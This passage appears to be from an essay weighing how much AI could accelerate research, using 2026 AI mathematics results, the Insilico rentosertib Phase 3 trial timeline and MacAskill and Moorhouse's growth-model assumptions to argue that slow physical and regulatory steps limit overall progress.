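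Yudkowsky and Soares also use the history of general relativity. Astronomers first tested Einstein's theory on new data in 1919, more than three years after he completed it, by photographing stars near the Sun during an eclipse. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the wait hardly mattered, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's could not. This is a fair example of learning more from old data, but a favourable one for their argument. The theory turned out to be right and the decisive measurement already existed, whereas the particle physicists in Amodei's list have no such measurement.

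Their other example is the Human Genome Project, which researchers expected to take 15 years. They finished two years early and mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. Continued work on the bottleneck made mapping far faster, but the project still took 13 years because the improvements came late. AI might find such improvements sooner, although some would need experiments.

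### Mathematics and a drug trial in 2026

Mathematics needs almost no experiments, and a computer can check a finished proof, so if thinking is the main constraint in any field, it should be in mathematics. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported that an internal model had produced new results on ten long-standing problems. Finding the solutions took about $2,000 worth of computing at the company's usual prices, and the model then wrote each proof in a form that a computer could check.

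The same month, Anthropic described in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) how Claude had tried, and so far failed, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the numbers at which a certain function equals zero. The attempt did raise the minimum share of those numbers known to obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. In September, OpenAI's internal model settled a question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. This was the second of the seven Millennium Prize problems to be solved, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

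Drug development has been much slower. Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The company Insilico used AI to find both the molecule and the protein it acts on. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had received the drug in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that usually comes before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

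Insilico Medicine's head, Alex Zhavoronkov, says AI has cut the search for a drug candidate to between 9 and 18 months. "But after that, you’re moving with the speed of traffic," he told reporters (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). Insilico identified the protein at the end of 2019 and hopes for approval in September 2030, almost 11 years later. Even if AI had eliminated an 18-month search entirely, the total time would have fallen by only about a seventh.

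The timetable also shows which parts of the delay intelligence might shorten:

| Stage | Planned time |
|---|---|
| Enrolling 320 patients | 26 months |
| Treating the last patients for 52 weeks and analysing the results | 13 months |
| Preparing the application | 3 months |
| Review by the regulator | 6 months |

Finding patients takes more than half of the four years. With about 50 hospitals and clinics taking part, each would enrol one patient every four months. If 200 sites each enrolled patients at the same rate, enrolment would take six and a half months, and approval could come more than a year and a half sooner. Enrolment is limited by the number of suitable patients and by money and organisation, and AI could help with the last two.

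The year of treatment is harder to shorten. In the earlier Phase 2a trial, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more after 12 weeks, according to Insilico Medicine. Accepting a 12-week result would save 40 weeks but leave doctors less sure that the benefit lasts. Rules also add delays. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a US regulator met to discuss the first Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the law requires 15 days' notice.

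Mathematics and medicine in 2026 fit the idea that abundant thinking helps most where thinking was the bottleneck. They are weaker evidence about what much more capable AI could do, because it might design a different kind of clinical trial. But it would have to persuade regulators to accept the new design, and they would probably ask for evidence from conventional trials first.

### Average progress and the slowest field

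MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that drug development would speed up less than mathematics, but still expect AI to bring a century of technological progress within a decade. That requires progress ten times as fast as now. They assume that extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work, with λ at 0.75, so research effort first has to rise 21.5-fold (10^(1/0.75)). Because ideas get harder to find, effort then has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4% to sustain that pace. The total increase over ten years is about 620-fold. Even in their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort.

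This large margin depends on how well thinking can replace physical work. To allow for experiments and equipment, they give thinking a weight of 70% in research and set σ at 1, which means that more thinking can always make up for a lack of equipment. This raises the required increase to 10,000-fold, still far below ten million. If σ were 0.5, unlimited thinking without more equipment could raise total research effort only 3.3-fold, and progress would be about 2.5 times as fast instead of ten times.

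They also consider a model in which extra researchers gradually run out of work they can do in parallel. In this model, ten million times the research effort makes progress only 13 times as fast, even if ideas never get harder to find. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade is then no longer clear.

They reply that AI would design far better experiments and that investors would pay for much more equipment, so physical inputs would not stay fixed. They also argue that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computing and fields that rely on simulation could make up for slow ones. The argument about equipment is convincing over ten years but less so over two, because factories take a long time to build. Averaging is a reasonable way to measure how much the world changes, but a breakthrough in mathematics would do little for someone waiting for a drug.

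Technology as a whole would reach its limits only when the slowest field did, however fast the average field was. If nine fields took ten years and the tenth took 60, the whole would take 60. AI could reach its own limits much earlier, because designing chips and building power stations don't depend on finishing drug trials.

Research on ageing may be among the last to finish. Zhavoronkov believes that the protein that rentosertib blocks also plays a part in ageing. A trial of whether a drug helps healthy 50-year-olds live longer would take decades, however quickly AI found the drug. Researchers could instead look for signs in the blood that predict how long people live, using samples that hospitals stored decades ago from people who have since died. That might take only months, but it would not prove that a drug that improves those signs makes anyone live longer.
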